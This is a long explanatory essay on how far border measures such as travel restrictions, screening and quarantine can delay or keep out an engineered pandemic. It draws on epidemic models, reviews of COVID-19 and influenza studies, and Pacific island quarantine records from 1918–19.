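# How much border controls can delay or contain an engineered pandemic

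## Border measures and how epidemics cross borders

Border measures are health measures that governments apply to people crossing a border: limits on who may travel, health checks, quarantine and closure. Medieval ports quarantined travellers who came by sea, and states have more recently used border measures against SARS, Ebola and tuberculosis. Up to a quarter of countries used them in earlier outbreaks, according to *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* (Lee, Grépin and colleagues, 2021). Virtually every country used them during COVID-19.

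People still disagree about what this achieved. The disagreement matters for a possibly worse threat, an engineered pandemic, which is one caused by a pathogen that people deliberately altered or designed. If such a pathogen began to spread, could a country keep it out or only delay its arrival, and for how long?

### The measures and where they act

A travel restriction reduces or bans travel from some or all places, and a travel ban is a complete restriction. A border closure halts nearly all arrivals, usually with exceptions for freight and returning citizens. Politicians and journalists use "travel ban" and "border closure" loosely. Lee and colleagues found that few if any countries sealed their borders or banned travel outright during COVID-19; most restricted some traffic and managed the rest. The "travel ban" that the United States announced on 2 February 2020 applied to foreigners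 who had been in China in the previous 14 days, but not to Americans who had. A report that a closure failed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people were still crossing.

Screening means checking travellers for symptoms or infection, either before departure (exit screening) or on arrival (entry screening). Staff may use a thermal scanner to look for fever, a questionnaire about recent contacts, or a laboratory test such as PCR, which detects the pathogen's genetic material. Quarantine keeps arrivals apart from other people for a set time, whether or not they are known to be infected. *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Grépin, Aston and Burns, 2023) distinguishes quarantine from isolation, which applies to people with a known infection, but notes that researchers and officials often use the two terms interchangeably.

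Travel restrictions, exit screening and pre-departure tests apply before the traveller reaches the border, entry screening applies at the border, and quarantine, repeat tests and contact tracing (finding the people an infected person has met) apply after the traveller has crossed it. Companies can act sooner than governments. The airline KLM stopped flying to Shanghai and Beijing on 29 January 2020, seven weeks before the Dutch government restricted its border. Government measures come under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding World Health Organization rules on reporting outbreaks and on health measures that affect travel and trade.

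### One infected traveller

Which of these measures can stop an infected person depends largely on the latent period, which is the time from infection to becoming infectious, and the incubation period, which is the time from infection to first symptoms. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent and incubation periods of Delta, BA.1, and BA.2 variant cases*, estimated both from ten local COVID-19 outbreaks in China, using the first detectable virus as a stand-in for the start of infectiousness. The latent period averaged 4.4 days for Delta and 2.5 days for BA.1, an early form of Omicron, while the incubation period averaged 5.0 and 3.4 days. People could therefore pass on the virus for most of a day before they felt ill.

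Suppose a man catches Delta at a family dinner and flies abroad two days later. A travel restriction could stop him before he leaves, unless he holds the destination's passport or travels through a third country that the rule does not cover. He has no fever for the airport's thermal scanner to detect. A questionnaire helps only if he knows that someone at the dinner was infected and admits it. A PCR test would probably come back negative, because three-quarters of Delta cases took more than 2.6 days to begin shedding virus. When he lands twelve hours later, entry screening repeats the same checks with much the same result.

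An infected traveller may become infectious about two days after landing, while he still feels well. In a quarantine hotel he can infect few people beyond the staff and the guests near him. At home he can infect his family and, if he takes the train to work, other passengers. If he has a cough by the next day, how many more people he infects depends largely on whether he stays in and reports it. *Effectiveness of interventions targeting air travellers for delaying local outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2* (Clifford, Pearson and colleagues, 2020) models this last line of defence as "sensitisation", in which posters and handouts urge arrivals to isolate at the first symptom so that contact tracing can start early.

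The necessary length of a quarantine depends more on the longest incubation periods than on the average. Li and colleagues estimated that 98 per cent of people who developed symptoms from the Delta variant did so within 11.6 days of exposure. A 14-day quarantine covers nearly all of these cases, but a seven-day quarantine misses some of those with longer incubation periods unless staff test people before release.

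The man in the example is fairly typical. *Estimated effectiveness of symptom and risk screening* (Gostic, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) examined 104 early COVID-19 cases in travellers with known dates of travel and first symptoms. Symptoms began after the day of travel in 75 of them and on the day itself in another 15. Screening misses a larger share of infected travellers when the epidemic is growing at the source. When infections double every five days, half of all infections are less than five days old, so many infected travellers do not yet have symptoms that a scanner could detect.

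In the 2003 SARS outbreak, some people fell ill before they became infectious, so health workers could isolate them before they could infect others. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* gives this as a possible reason SARS was far easier to control than COVID-19.

### From one arrival to an outbreak

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows only while R is above 1. With R at 2, 10 cases lead to 20 more, then 40, then 80. With R at 0.8, 10 cases lead to 8 more, then about 6, and transmission eventually stops.

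R is the average number of people each infected person infects, but it doesn't measure how quickly an epidemic grows. The doubling time does, because it is how long the number of infections takes to double. It equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the daily growth rate. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* uses a growth rate of 0.14 a day for the early epidemic in China, which gives a doubling time of 5.0 days. At that rate, 100 infections become 6,400 in 30 days.

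An importation is the arrival of an infected person in a place where the disease is not spreading. In early October 2026, for instance, a man who had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo travelled through Uganda and tested positive for Ebola on reaching Kenya, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). The expected number of importations is the number of travellers multiplied by the share of them who are infected. If 5,000 people arrive each week and one in 10,000 is infected, the expected number is 0.5 a week. If the infected share doubles every five days, then after 20 days one in 625 is infected and the same traffic brings eight importations a week. Cutting travel by 90% at that point would reduce this to 0.8 a week, which is still more than the original 0.5.

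An infected traveller may infect nobody, perhaps because they live alone or see no one while they are ill. R is an average, and for some diseases the number of people each case infects varies greatly. Nielsen, Sneppen and Simonsen (2023), in *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases*, report that 10 to 20 per cent of people infected with the COVID-19 virus caused about 80 per cent of new infections. Most of the others infected very few people or none. Influenza spreads more evenly. Epidemiologists measure this variation with a dispersion parameter, k. A small k means that a few people cause most of the infections.

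R and k together give the chance, q, that one infected arrival starts an outbreak. Clifford and colleagues obtain it by solving

(1 + Rq/k)^(−k) = 1 − q.

The right-hand side is the chance that the chain of infections dies out. The left-hand side is the chance that every branch dies out, averaged over the number of people the traveller might infect. When k is 1, the solution is 1 − 1/R. For several independent arrivals, the chances of extinction are multiplied, so the risk from i arrivals is 1 − (1 − q)^i, the form that *Risk Assessment of Novel Coronavirus COVID-19 Outbreaks Outside China* uses. The results below are for R = 2.5.

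| Importations | Chance of an outbreak, k = 1 (closer to influenza) | Chance of an outbreak, k = 0.1 (very uneven spread) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 2 | 84% | 26% |
| 5 | 99% | 53% |
| 10 | over 99% | 78% |
| 20 | over 99% | 95% |

Early estimates of k for COVID-19 differed considerably. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts it at about 0.1, whereas Clifford and colleagues used 0.54 as their main value, which gives a single infected arrival a 46 per cent chance of starting an outbreak. On the lower estimate, six in seven importations do not start one, so a country that receives two infected travellers will probably avoid an outbreak, but a country that receives 20 probably will not.

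Conditions inside the border also matter. If people in the destination already meet less often, so that R there is 1.25 instead of 2.5, the 14 per cent in the table falls to about 4 per cent. Border and domestic measures therefore strengthen each other, and studies that credit the whole result to one of them are mistaken.

Genetic evidence from Boston shows the same pattern in a real epidemic. *Phylogenetic analysis of SARS-CoV-2 in Boston highlights the impact of superspreading events* identifies more than 120 separate introductions of the virus in three months, a small minority of which led to most of the observed cases. The virus entered one nursing facility at least twice, and no one could have known on entry which introduction would spread. One spread widely there and killed many people, while the other one or two led to six cases in total.

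### Delay, reduction and exclusion

A government may use border measures to delay a disease's arrival, to reduce the number of importations, or to keep the disease out altogether. People arguing over whether the measures "work" often mix these aims. Grépin and colleagues point out that governments changed their goals during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that applying a single definition of effectiveness to all these goals can be problematic.

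The delay from a border measure is the number of days by which it postpones the start of local spread. It depends on the epidemic's doubling time and on how early the measure starts, and it helps only if people use the extra time.

How much a given percentage reduction in imported cases matters depends on how many infections a country already has. Twenty imported cases make little difference in a country with 10,000 local infections, but any one of them could start the epidemic in a country with none. Martignoni, Arino and Hurford (2024), in *Is SARS-CoV-2 elimination or mitigation best?*, think this has misled some readers, who concluded that travel measures were unimportant everywhere because many studies found they made little difference during domestic outbreaks.

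An exclusion or elimination strategy is the hardest test of border controls. It aims to keep a disease out of a place entirely, or to drive local spread back to zero and hold it there. The alternative, mitigation, accepts some local spread and tries to keep it within what hospitals can handle. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, stress that the same measure serves a different purpose under each strategy. A lockdown for elimination runs for a few weeks until transmission stops, while a lockdown for mitigation lowers the peak of infections and may have to continue at varying strength for much longer. They argue that border closure may be the most critical part of elimination, and that it has to last as long as the response does.

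A region can also keep a virus out for a time and then fail. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador went ten months between the last case of its first COVID-19 outbreak and the start of its next one in February 2021. The gaps between outbreaks shortened when the Delta variant arrived, and the province could no longer eliminate the virus once Omicron arrived.

A measure that cuts importations by 90 per cent, from 20 to two, can thus count as a success or a failure, depending on the aim. With k at 0.1, it lowers the risk of an outbreak from 95 per cent to 26 per cent. If the epidemic abroad is still growing, though, more infected travellers will arrive, and the country will face the risk of an outbreak again next month.

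### Engineered pandemics and the three views

An engineered pathogen could spread faster than natural ones, which would shorten any delay gained from border controls, or it could take longer to cause symptoms, so that more infected travellers would appear healthy. A deliberate release could also start in more than one country, and restricting travel from only one of them would not stop infected people arriving from the others. Boyd and colleagues add that advances in artificial intelligence could make such pathogens easier to create.

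There are three views on what border measures could do in that case. The first is that travel restrictions can only delay an epidemic. In *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, Ryu, Gao and colleagues (2020) reviewed 15 studies and concluded that border measures might delay a local influenza epidemic by a few days or weeks but were unlikely to prevent importation. In a COVID-19 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health evidence, the modelled delays ranged from less than a day to 85 days, but the reviewers had very little confidence in these figures.

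Another view holds that isolated places can keep a pandemic out. In support of this, the influenza review also reports that strict maritime quarantine in 1918–19 kept the disease off four Pacific islands for three to 30 months. Boyd and colleagues found that keeping COVID-19 out was associated with lower excess mortality (deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years), as were stringent border restrictions on islands. The most ambitious version of this view is the island refuge, an island that stays free of a catastrophic pandemic and so preserves its people and institutions.

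Both views can be right, one about a continental travel hub and the other about a remote island. The view that a deliberate attack would get past borders is an objection to both, since border measures do little against a disease that is already spreading inside the country when the government learns of it.

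## The view that travel restrictions only buy time

Most epidemic modellers who studied travel restrictions before 2020 concluded that a restriction postpones an epidemic by days or weeks but does not prevent it. SPI-M-O (2020), the British government's advisory group of pandemic modellers, estimated on 3 February that a 90 per cent cut in travel from China might delay a British COVID-19 epidemic by up to two weeks. The government's scientific advisers had asked whether any combination of measures could delay the epidemic by a month. The modellers expected no single measure to do so, and could not say whether a combination would.

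The reasoning behind such estimates takes a few lines of algebra, and it also explains why models of different diseases and places give similar answers.

### The delay formula

Suppose that infections at the source double every T days and that a constant share of infected people travel. The number of infected travellers then doubles every T days too. If A infected people arrive today, A × 2^(t/T) will arrive on a day t days from now. A restriction that stops a fraction c of all travellers reduces this to (1 − c) × A × 2^(t/T). The flow is back at A when 2^(t/T) equals 1/(1 − c), so the delay D is

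D = T × log2(1/(1 − c)).

The logarithm is the number of times infections at the source must double to offset the restriction. If a restriction lets through one traveller in eight, that takes three doublings, so the delay is three doubling times. The table gives the delay for several restrictions and doubling times.

| Share of travel stopped | Infections double every 2.5 days | Every 5 days | Every 10 days |
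|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| 90% | 8 days | 17 days | 33 days |
| 99% | 17 days | 33 days | 66 days |
| 99.9% | 25 days | 50 days | 100 days |

If cases double every five days, stopping the first 90 per cent of travellers delays the epidemic by 17 days. Stopping the next 9 per cent adds another 17 days, and so does stopping the next 0.9 per cent. Small exemptions can therefore shorten the delay considerably. If returning citizens make up a tenth of arrivals and are as likely as anyone else to be infected, a rule that lets them in without quarantine cannot delay the epidemic by more than 17 days, even if it keeps out everyone else.

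Halving travel delays a disease's arrival by only one doubling time. Clemens and Ginn, writing for Think Global Health, found a similar delay using data from four past pandemics. They estimated that if the average country had permanently halved all arrivals before the pandemic, including returning citizens, the disease would have reached it one to two weeks later.

The formula assumes that infections keep growing exponentially, that all infected travellers come from one source, and that nobody changes their behaviour. Assuming a single source usually makes a restriction look more effective than it is. Suppose a government stops 99 per cent of direct travel from the affected country, but 5 per cent of infected travellers come through a third country that the rule does not cover. The number of infected arrivals then falls by only 94 per cent, and the delay shrinks from 33 days to about 20.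 But if people at the source begin to avoid one another, infections double more slowly and the same restriction causes a longer delay.

D is also an average. SPI-M-O pointed out that infected people arrive at random, so a restriction changes the odds of an early or late start but doesn't guarantee either. The group added that a restriction has no effect if the disease is already spreading undetected in the destination.

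Medical Xpress (2024) reported research on the Nordic countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, when infections were already spreading in each country. Closing a border was likely to matter only where one country had much more infection than its neighbour and many people crossed between them. Sweden had far more cases than Finland in 2020, yet cross-border travel had little effect on Finland's epidemic in absolute terms.

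### Faster diseases leave less time

A disease can double quickly because each person infects many others or because each infection follows soon after the last. If everyone infects R others after exactly g days, the doubling time is g/log2(R). With g at five days, a 90 per cent restriction gives a delay of 28 days when R is 1.5, about 10 days when R is 3 and about six when R is 6. Halving g halves the delay, while doubling R from 3 to 6 shortens it by somewhat less than half.

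Caley, Becker and Philp (2007), in *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, modelled how long it would take an influenza epidemic abroad to start one at home. With 400 people a day leaving the source country and no countermeasures, the median wait was 57 days when R was 1.5 and 17 days when R was 3.5. With R at 1.5, cutting the number of travellers to 100 a day lengthened the median wait to 66 days, and cutting it to 10 a day lengthened it to 83. These gains of nine and 26 days are almost exactly what the formula gives for a doubling time of just under five days. Both are smaller than the 40-day difference between an R of 1.5 and an R of 3.5.

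Travel between cities follows the same pattern. In simulations by Wood, Zamani and colleagues (*Effects of Internal Border Control on Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, 2007), halving or doubling travel changed the delay by 1.5 to seven days. Adding a day to the latent period lengthened the delay by about 25 to 37 per cent, because the epidemic grew more slowly.

Nobody can work out in advance how long a border restriction would delay an engineered pandemic, and a government choosing a restriction in the first week might still not know the doubling time.

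### Influenza models

The formula describes one source and one destination, but a pandemic spreads through a network in which each infected city becomes a new source. In *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza* (2006), Cooper, Pitman and colleagues simulated this spread among 105 cities, using the number of airline seats between them. In the model, it was random whether an infected passenger boarded a plane and whether that passenger started an outbreak on arrival. The team fitted the model to the 1968–69 influenza pandemic, and the predicted epidemic peaks differed from the recorded ones by 31 days on average. They then ran it with 2002 air traffic and a pandemic that began in Hong Kong. Hong Kong restricted travel after 1,000 cases, and every other city did so after its first 100.

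The table gives the median delay in the epidemic peak when everyone is susceptible at the start.

| Share of air travel stopped | R = 1.8 | R = 3 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 days | 5 days | 4 days |
| 90% | 24 days | 16 days | 13 days |
| 99% | 49 days | 30 days | 23 days |
| 99.9% | 87 days | 48 days | 35 days |

When R is 3, each tenfold cut in the remaining travel adds roughly the same number of days of delay, as the formula predicts. Cooper and colleagues found that the delays do not add up as the disease moves from city to city, because the air network has too many alternative routes. They also rejected the conclusion of Hufnagel and colleagues, based on a model of SARS, that isolating the largest cities would guarantee success. Passengers who find one airport closed may travel through another.

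Reducing transmission inside cities was usually more effective than restricting travel between them. With R at 1.8, a 20 per cent cut in transmission delayed the peak by 51 days, about as much as stopping 99 per cent of flights. A 40 per cent cut delayed it by 309 days and spared more than half the cities a major epidemic. A modest reduction in daily contact slows the epidemic in every generation of infection, whereas a travel restriction removes a share of infected travellers once. With R at 5, however, the 20 per cent cut delayed the peak by 14 days, compared with 23 days for the 99 per cent travel restriction.

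The team chose assumptions that favoured travel restrictions. In the model, nobody travels while infectious, people without symptoms do not spread the virus, and there are no roads or ships, so the real delays would probably be shorter. Even with these assumptions, delays of six months or more were common only when cities stopped almost all flights after their first few cases. The team thought a delay of roughly six months was needed to matter clinically. They advised spending the money on reducing local transmission and controlling outbreaks at the source instead.

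In *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011) modelled the 2009 influenza pandemic, which was first detected in Mexico. They found that the delay followed a logarithm of the travel reduction, as in the formula, and that no country would have gained as much as 20 days, even if restrictions had begun up to six weeks before the international alert.

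### The Wuhan travel ban

On 23 January 2020, the Chinese government stopped travel into and out of Wuhan, where the COVID-19 epidemic had begun. Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated what this achieved in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, which became one of the most important pieces of evidence for the view that restrictions only buy time.

Their model, GLEAM, divides the world into more than 3,200 populations, most of them centred on an airport. Simulated people move between these according to airline and ground-travel data. Within each population, people go from susceptible to latent to infectious to removed (recovered, dead or isolated). The team started the epidemic with 40 infections in the second half of November 2019 and looked for the values of R that best reproduced the cases other countries had found in travellers from China. The average R was 2.57, with a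 doubling time of 4.2 days. At that speed the delay formula gives 14 days for a 90 per cent cut, which is also SPI-M-O's upper estimate.

The ban came too late to delay the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by more than three to five days. By 22 January, according to the model, Wuhan had about 118,000 infections and the rest of the mainland already had about 7,500. At a doubling time of 4.2 days, those 7,500 infections would grow to 118,000 in about 17 days, even without another traveller from Wuhan.

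The Wuhan travel ban had a larger effect abroad, because about 86 per cent of exported cases had come from Wuhan. Cases imported from mainland China fell by 77 per cent in early February and stayed low until the middle of the month. They then rose again as Shanghai, Beijing and other cities became the main sources.

By then, airlines and foreign governments were restricting travel to and from all of China. Nobody knew how much traffic had fallen, so Chinazzi and colleagues modelled cuts of 40 and 90 per cent, each with three levels of transmission inside China. The table shows how many imported cases other countries would detect each day by 1 March.

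| Transmission inside China | 40% less travel | 90% less travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 170 a day | 35 a day |
| 25% lower | 26 a day | 5 a day |
| 50% lower | under 10 a day | under 10 a day |

A 40 per cent cut in travel with slightly lower transmission did better than a 90 per cent cut alone. According to the study, even a sustained 90 per cent cut would change the course of the epidemic only modestly unless transmission also fell by half or more. With no change in transmission, a 90 per cent cut would delay the epidemic in mainland China by two weeks at most.

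The model has weaknesses. It sets the latent period equal to the incubation period, so nobody spreads the virus before feeling ill, and it assumes that everyone who lives near an airport is equally likely to fly. It also leaves out screening of passengers leaving Wuhan before the ban, for which the team found no reliable data. Its projections for Chinese provinces correlated well with reported cases (a correlation of 0.74) but were about four times as high, a gap the team attributed to undetected infections. The 77 per cent figure is easier to believe, because other researchers using different methods reached similar figures.

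### What the reviews concluded

*Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* (Mateus, Otete and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 23 studies, 19 of them mathematical models. International restrictions delayed the spread or peak of an epidemic by a few days to four months. They had little effect once R reached about 1.9, or when governments imposed them more than six weeks after the first notification. The review found no evidence that restrictions could contain influenza within a defined area.

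They also reported that travel restrictions reduced new cases by less than 3 per cent, but that figure comes from a model of domestic travel within the United States. In a Hong Kong model of international travel from the same review, stopping 99 per cent of arrivals by air, land and sea halved the total number of infections when R was 1.7. A short delay should barely change the total, since people in the destination still infect one another at the same rate once the disease arrives. The 3 per cent figure does not cover near-total restrictions.

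The Hong Kong model also shows how much leaving one route open can shorten the delay. With R at 1.4, stopping 99 per cent of travel by air, land and sea delayed the epidemic peak by three months. Stopping the same share of air and land travel but leaving the sea route open delayed it by three and a half weeks. Stopping air travel alone delayed it by two weeks at most.

Another study in the review, *A simple explanation for the low impact of border control* (2008), put the delay from stopping 99.9 per cent of infected arrivals at up to 35 days. The delay formula gives the same result if infections double every three and a half days. Such agreement is common in the literature, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because nearly all the models assume exponential growth at the source, which guarantees that the effect of a proportional cut in travel soon wears off.

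Ryu and colleagues had little more real-world evidence six years later. Their review, which the World Health Organization (WHO) funded for its influenza guidelines, found ten studies of travel restrictions, nine of them simulations. In the simulations, stopping 90 to 99 per cent of travel delayed the first imported case by one to eight weeks and the epidemic peak by one to 12 weeks. The reviewers rated the overall evidence as weak.

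The one study based on observed data found that influenza deaths in the United States peaked about two weeks late when international flights fell by 27 per cent. With a five-day doubling time, the formula would give a delay of only two days. Flights may matter more than the models predict, or something else may have held back influenza that winter, and data from a single season cannot show which.

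When WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency at the end of January 2020, it recommended no travel restrictions, in keeping with this evidence. Nearly every government imposed some anyway. A later review of 29 studies of their effects, *Evidence of the effectiveness of travel-related measures during the early phase* (Grépin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), was more favourable. Studies of the Wuhan ban consistently found that it had cut exported cases by 70 to 80 per cent in the first weeks. The review concluded that travel measures had played an important part in the early course of the pandemic, and that governments should assess them outbreak by outbreak instead of assuming that they fail.

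The change came partly from what researchers were studying. The influenza models mostly dealt with hypothetical restrictions, while the COVID-19 studies dealt mainly with a real restriction at the source, which protected every destination at once. The COVID-19 studies also tended to count exported cases, whereas the influenza studies counted days of delay. A 70 to 80 per cent fall in exported cases is equivalent to a delay of about two doubling times, or nine to 12 days if infections double every five days, so the same result can seem more impressive as a percentage than as a delay.

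In *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics*, Anzai and colleagues (2020) estimated that the Wuhan ban prevented 226 exported cases worldwide between 28 January and 6 February, a reduction of 70 per cent. But they estimated that it delayed a major outbreak in Japan by less than a day if R was between 2.2 and 3.7, and by one or two days if R was 1.5. They calculated how much the fall in imported cases reduced the chance of an outbreak. If a disease spreads fairly evenly, cutting infected arrivals by 70 per cent, from 20 to six, still leaves an outbreak almost certain.

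Other delays in the 2021 review were longer. Flight suspensions by airlines postponed the first case in other countries by four to five days on average, and by more than ten days in Ethiopia and Qatar. In one model, Australia's ban on flights from China delayed widespread transmission in Australia by about four weeks. In the same model, a ban on flights from Iran and South Korea, starting on 2 March, made almost no difference.

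Grépin, Ho and colleagues rated the quality of these studies as low. All but three were modelling studies, and few separated the effect of travel measures from that of other government measures. Several studies of foreign restrictions did not account for the Wuhan ban, so they probably overestimated the effect of those restrictions. Nearly all the evidence concerned the first export of cases from one country. The review gives good reason to think that a fast restriction at the source can sharply reduce exported cases for a few weeks, but it contains little evidence that the effect lasts.

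### When the epidemic at the source ends

The delay formula assumes that the epidemic at the source grows indefinitely, so even the smallest leak eventually lets the disease through. Real epidemics peak, either because people bring them under control or because the virus runs out of people to infect, so only a limited number of infected people will ever try to travel. The formula's error matters most for the strictest restrictions.

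Suppose 6 million people at the source catch the disease over the whole epidemic, and one in 10,000 of them would normally fly to a particular country while infected. That makes 600 infected travellers. Stopping 90 per cent of travel leaves 60, which is almost certainly enough to start an outbreak. Stopping 99 per cent leaves six. Stopping 99.9 per cent until the epidemic is over leaves an average of 0.6, so the country may never receive an infected traveller, even though the formula would give a delay of 50 days.

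The total is smaller still if health workers at the source end the outbreak early, and then even a moderate restriction may keep the disease from spreading abroad. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2020), in *Eliminating COVID-19*, modeled how travel and local control combine. They agree that restricting travel alone only delays an epidemic. They therefore assume that each infected region eventually imposes social distancing strong enough to bring R below 1. The disease then dies out if each infected region infects, on average, fewer than one other region before its own outbreak ends.

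This average is proportional to the amount of travel, but it grows exponentially with the time a region waits before acting. With the values chosen for COVID-19, the equation gives each region about seven days from the start of local spread to impose distancing. Cutting travel by 75 per cent extends this limit to about 13 days. The delay formula also gives six extra days for this cut when infections double every three days, as they do in this model. Here, though, those six days can make the difference between the disease dying out and continuing to spread.

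Influenza simulations by Cooper and colleagues show how strict a restriction must be without such local control. In their main scenario, R was at most 1.8 and 40 per cent of people were immune at the start. Stopping 99 per cent of flights from affected cities still left practically every city with a major epidemic, while stopping 99.9 per cent spared 12 per cent of cities. With R at 3 or 5 and nobody immune, stopping 99.9 per cent of flights spared only 1 per cent. Most of the cities in the model were busy air hubs, and each city with an epidemic sent infected passengers to the others.

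## The view that isolated places can keep a pandemic out

A country that admits almost nobody might not receive an infected traveller before the pandemic abroad ends. Several researchers therefore argue that some places could keep a pandemic out by closing their borders early. They include Matt Boyd of Adapt Research, Nick Wilson and Michael Baker of the University of Otago in New Zealand, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They do not expect every country to manage this, but they argue that if a pandemic threatened civilisation, a few places that escaped could preserve the people and skills needed to rebuild it.

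### The chance of escape

Suppose N infected people would travel to a country over the whole pandemic if it left its border open. Its border measures let a fraction f of them into the community while they are still infectious, and each of these starts an outbreak with probability p (the same quantity as q in the earlier equation). The country can then expect N × f × p outbreaks. If the travellers are independent of one another, the chance that none of them starts an outbreak is (1 − fp)^N. When fp is small, this is almost equal to

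exp(−N × f × p).

The table gives this chance of escape for p = 0.3.

| Infected people who would travel (N) | Share let through (f) | Expected infected arrivals | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 74% |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 74% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 97% |

A country that would receive 10,000 infected travellers must stop all but one of them to have a 74 per cent chance of escaping the pandemic. An island that would receive 100 has the same chance if it stops all but one, so its border can let through a share a hundred times as large. If that share stays the same, ten times as many infected travellers raise the chance of escape to the tenth power, which reduces 74 per cent to 5 per cent.

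Remoteness lowers N because few people visit. It also tends to lower f, because officials can give 50 arrivals a month separate rooms and test them repeatedly, which they could not do for 50,000 a day. Remote islands also have no land borders that people could cross to avoid these checks.

The formula does not include a doubling time, because it counts infected travellers over the whole pandemic. The border measures therefore have to keep working until the disease abroad dies out or people at home have a vaccine.

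### Seventeen Pacific islands

*Small islands and pandemic influenza* (Eichner, Schwehm and colleagues, 2009) calculated the chance that each of 17 Pacific island countries and territories would escape a pandemic, using their actual visitor numbers. It covered two reductions in travel, each lasting the whole pandemic. A 79 per cent cut matched the voluntary fall in travel between Hong Kong and the United States during SARS. A 99 per cent cut represented an official closure that still let in diplomats, emergency travellers and the occasional illegal yacht. The model included no screening or quarantine. The table shows results for five of the 17.

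| Island country | Arrivals a year | 99% less travel, R = 1.5 | 99% less travel, R = 3 | 79% less travel, R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 596,084 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Tonga | 63,451 | 32% | 2% | under 1% |
| Solomon Islands | 13,748 | 78% | 44% | under 1% |
| Kiribati | 4,704 | 92% | 75% | 17% |
| Tuvalu | 1,130 | 98% | 93% | 65% |

Even with 99 per cent less travel, only six of the 17 islands had a better than even chance of escaping the pandemic when R was 1.5, and only four when R was 3. An island could admit 380 travellers during the pandemic and still have an even chance of escape if R was 1.5, 155 if R was 2.25 and 115 if R was 3. These totals include healthy travellers. The true odds may be worse, because some islands' records left out arrivals by sea or returning citizens.

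The limit falls from 380 to 115 for two reasons. In a simple epidemic model without precautions, a disease infects 58 per cent of people if R is 1.5 and 94 per cent if R is 3, so more travellers are infected. The chance that an infected arrival starts an outbreak also doubles, from 33 to 67 per cent if k is 1. Together these changes multiply the risk from each traveller by 3.2, which accounts for nearly all of the fall.

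But neither share can exceed 100 per cent, so even an extremely transmissible disease would lower the limit only from 115 travellers to about 70. For an island that relies on keeping everyone out, an increase in R from 3 to 10 therefore does less damage than an increase from 1.5 to 3. The larger danger is that quarantine staff would catch the disease more easily and that the island would struggle to stop any outbreak.

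Eichner and colleagues concluded that most islands would need other measures as well as travel cuts. Checking visitors for symptoms would help only a little, because nearly three-quarters of infected visitors in the model had none on arrival. These checks raised Tonga's chance of escaping the pandemic from 32 to 46 per cent when R was 1.5.

Quarantine would do much more. Nishiura, Wilson and Baker (2009), in *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations*, estimated that 4.7 days of quarantine would prevent the release of 95 per cent of infectious travellers, and 8.6 days would prevent 99 per cent. If a 99 per cent cut in travel is combined with a quarantine that stops 99 per cent of the remaining infections, f is one in 10,000. With R at 3, Tonga's chance of escape then rises from 2 to 96 per cent, and Fiji's from almost zero to about 70 per cent.

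This combination is the best argument for closure, but it depends on a nearly perfect quarantine. Nishiura and colleagues assumed that nobody catches influenza inside the facility, that staff notice everyone who falls ill, and that the incubation period is as short as that of seasonal influenza.

### Island closures in 1918–19

The 1918–19 influenza pandemic tested this idea. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) examined records from 11 South Pacific countries and territories. Four had a strict quarantine, in which officials watched all passengers and crew for several days before letting anyone ashore. The table compares these four with some of the others.

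| Place | Border measure | Influenza arrived | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | 5-day quarantine | 1920 | 0 |
| New Caledonia | 7-day quarantine | July 1921 | under 10 |
| Tasmania | 7-day quarantine | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | 7-day quarantine | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Quarantine only for people with symptoms | November 1918 | 52 |
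| Tahiti | Quarantine only for people with symptoms | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | November 1918 | 220 |

The clearest comparison is between the two Samoas, which are close neighbours and were served by the same shipping lines. The steamer *Talune* brought influenza to Western Samoa on its monthly supply run, and about a fifth of the population died. American Samoa began its quarantine on 23 November 1918 and had no influenza deaths.

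Quarantine doesn't explain all the differences in the table. New Zealand had no systematic border control, yet its death rate was a seventh of Fiji's. McLeod and colleagues thought that earlier immunity, poverty and crowding might explain part of the variation, but the records were too poor to check. They doubted that remoteness alone had protected the four successful places, because influenza reached almost every other island in the region.

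Influenza eventually reached all four places, but the long delays seem to have saved many lives. When it reached American Samoa in 1920, officials recorded no influenza deaths among about 8,000 people, and Tasmania's chief health officer described a milder illness than the one on the mainland. The virus may have weakened by then, though McLeod and colleagues found little evidence for this or any other explanation.

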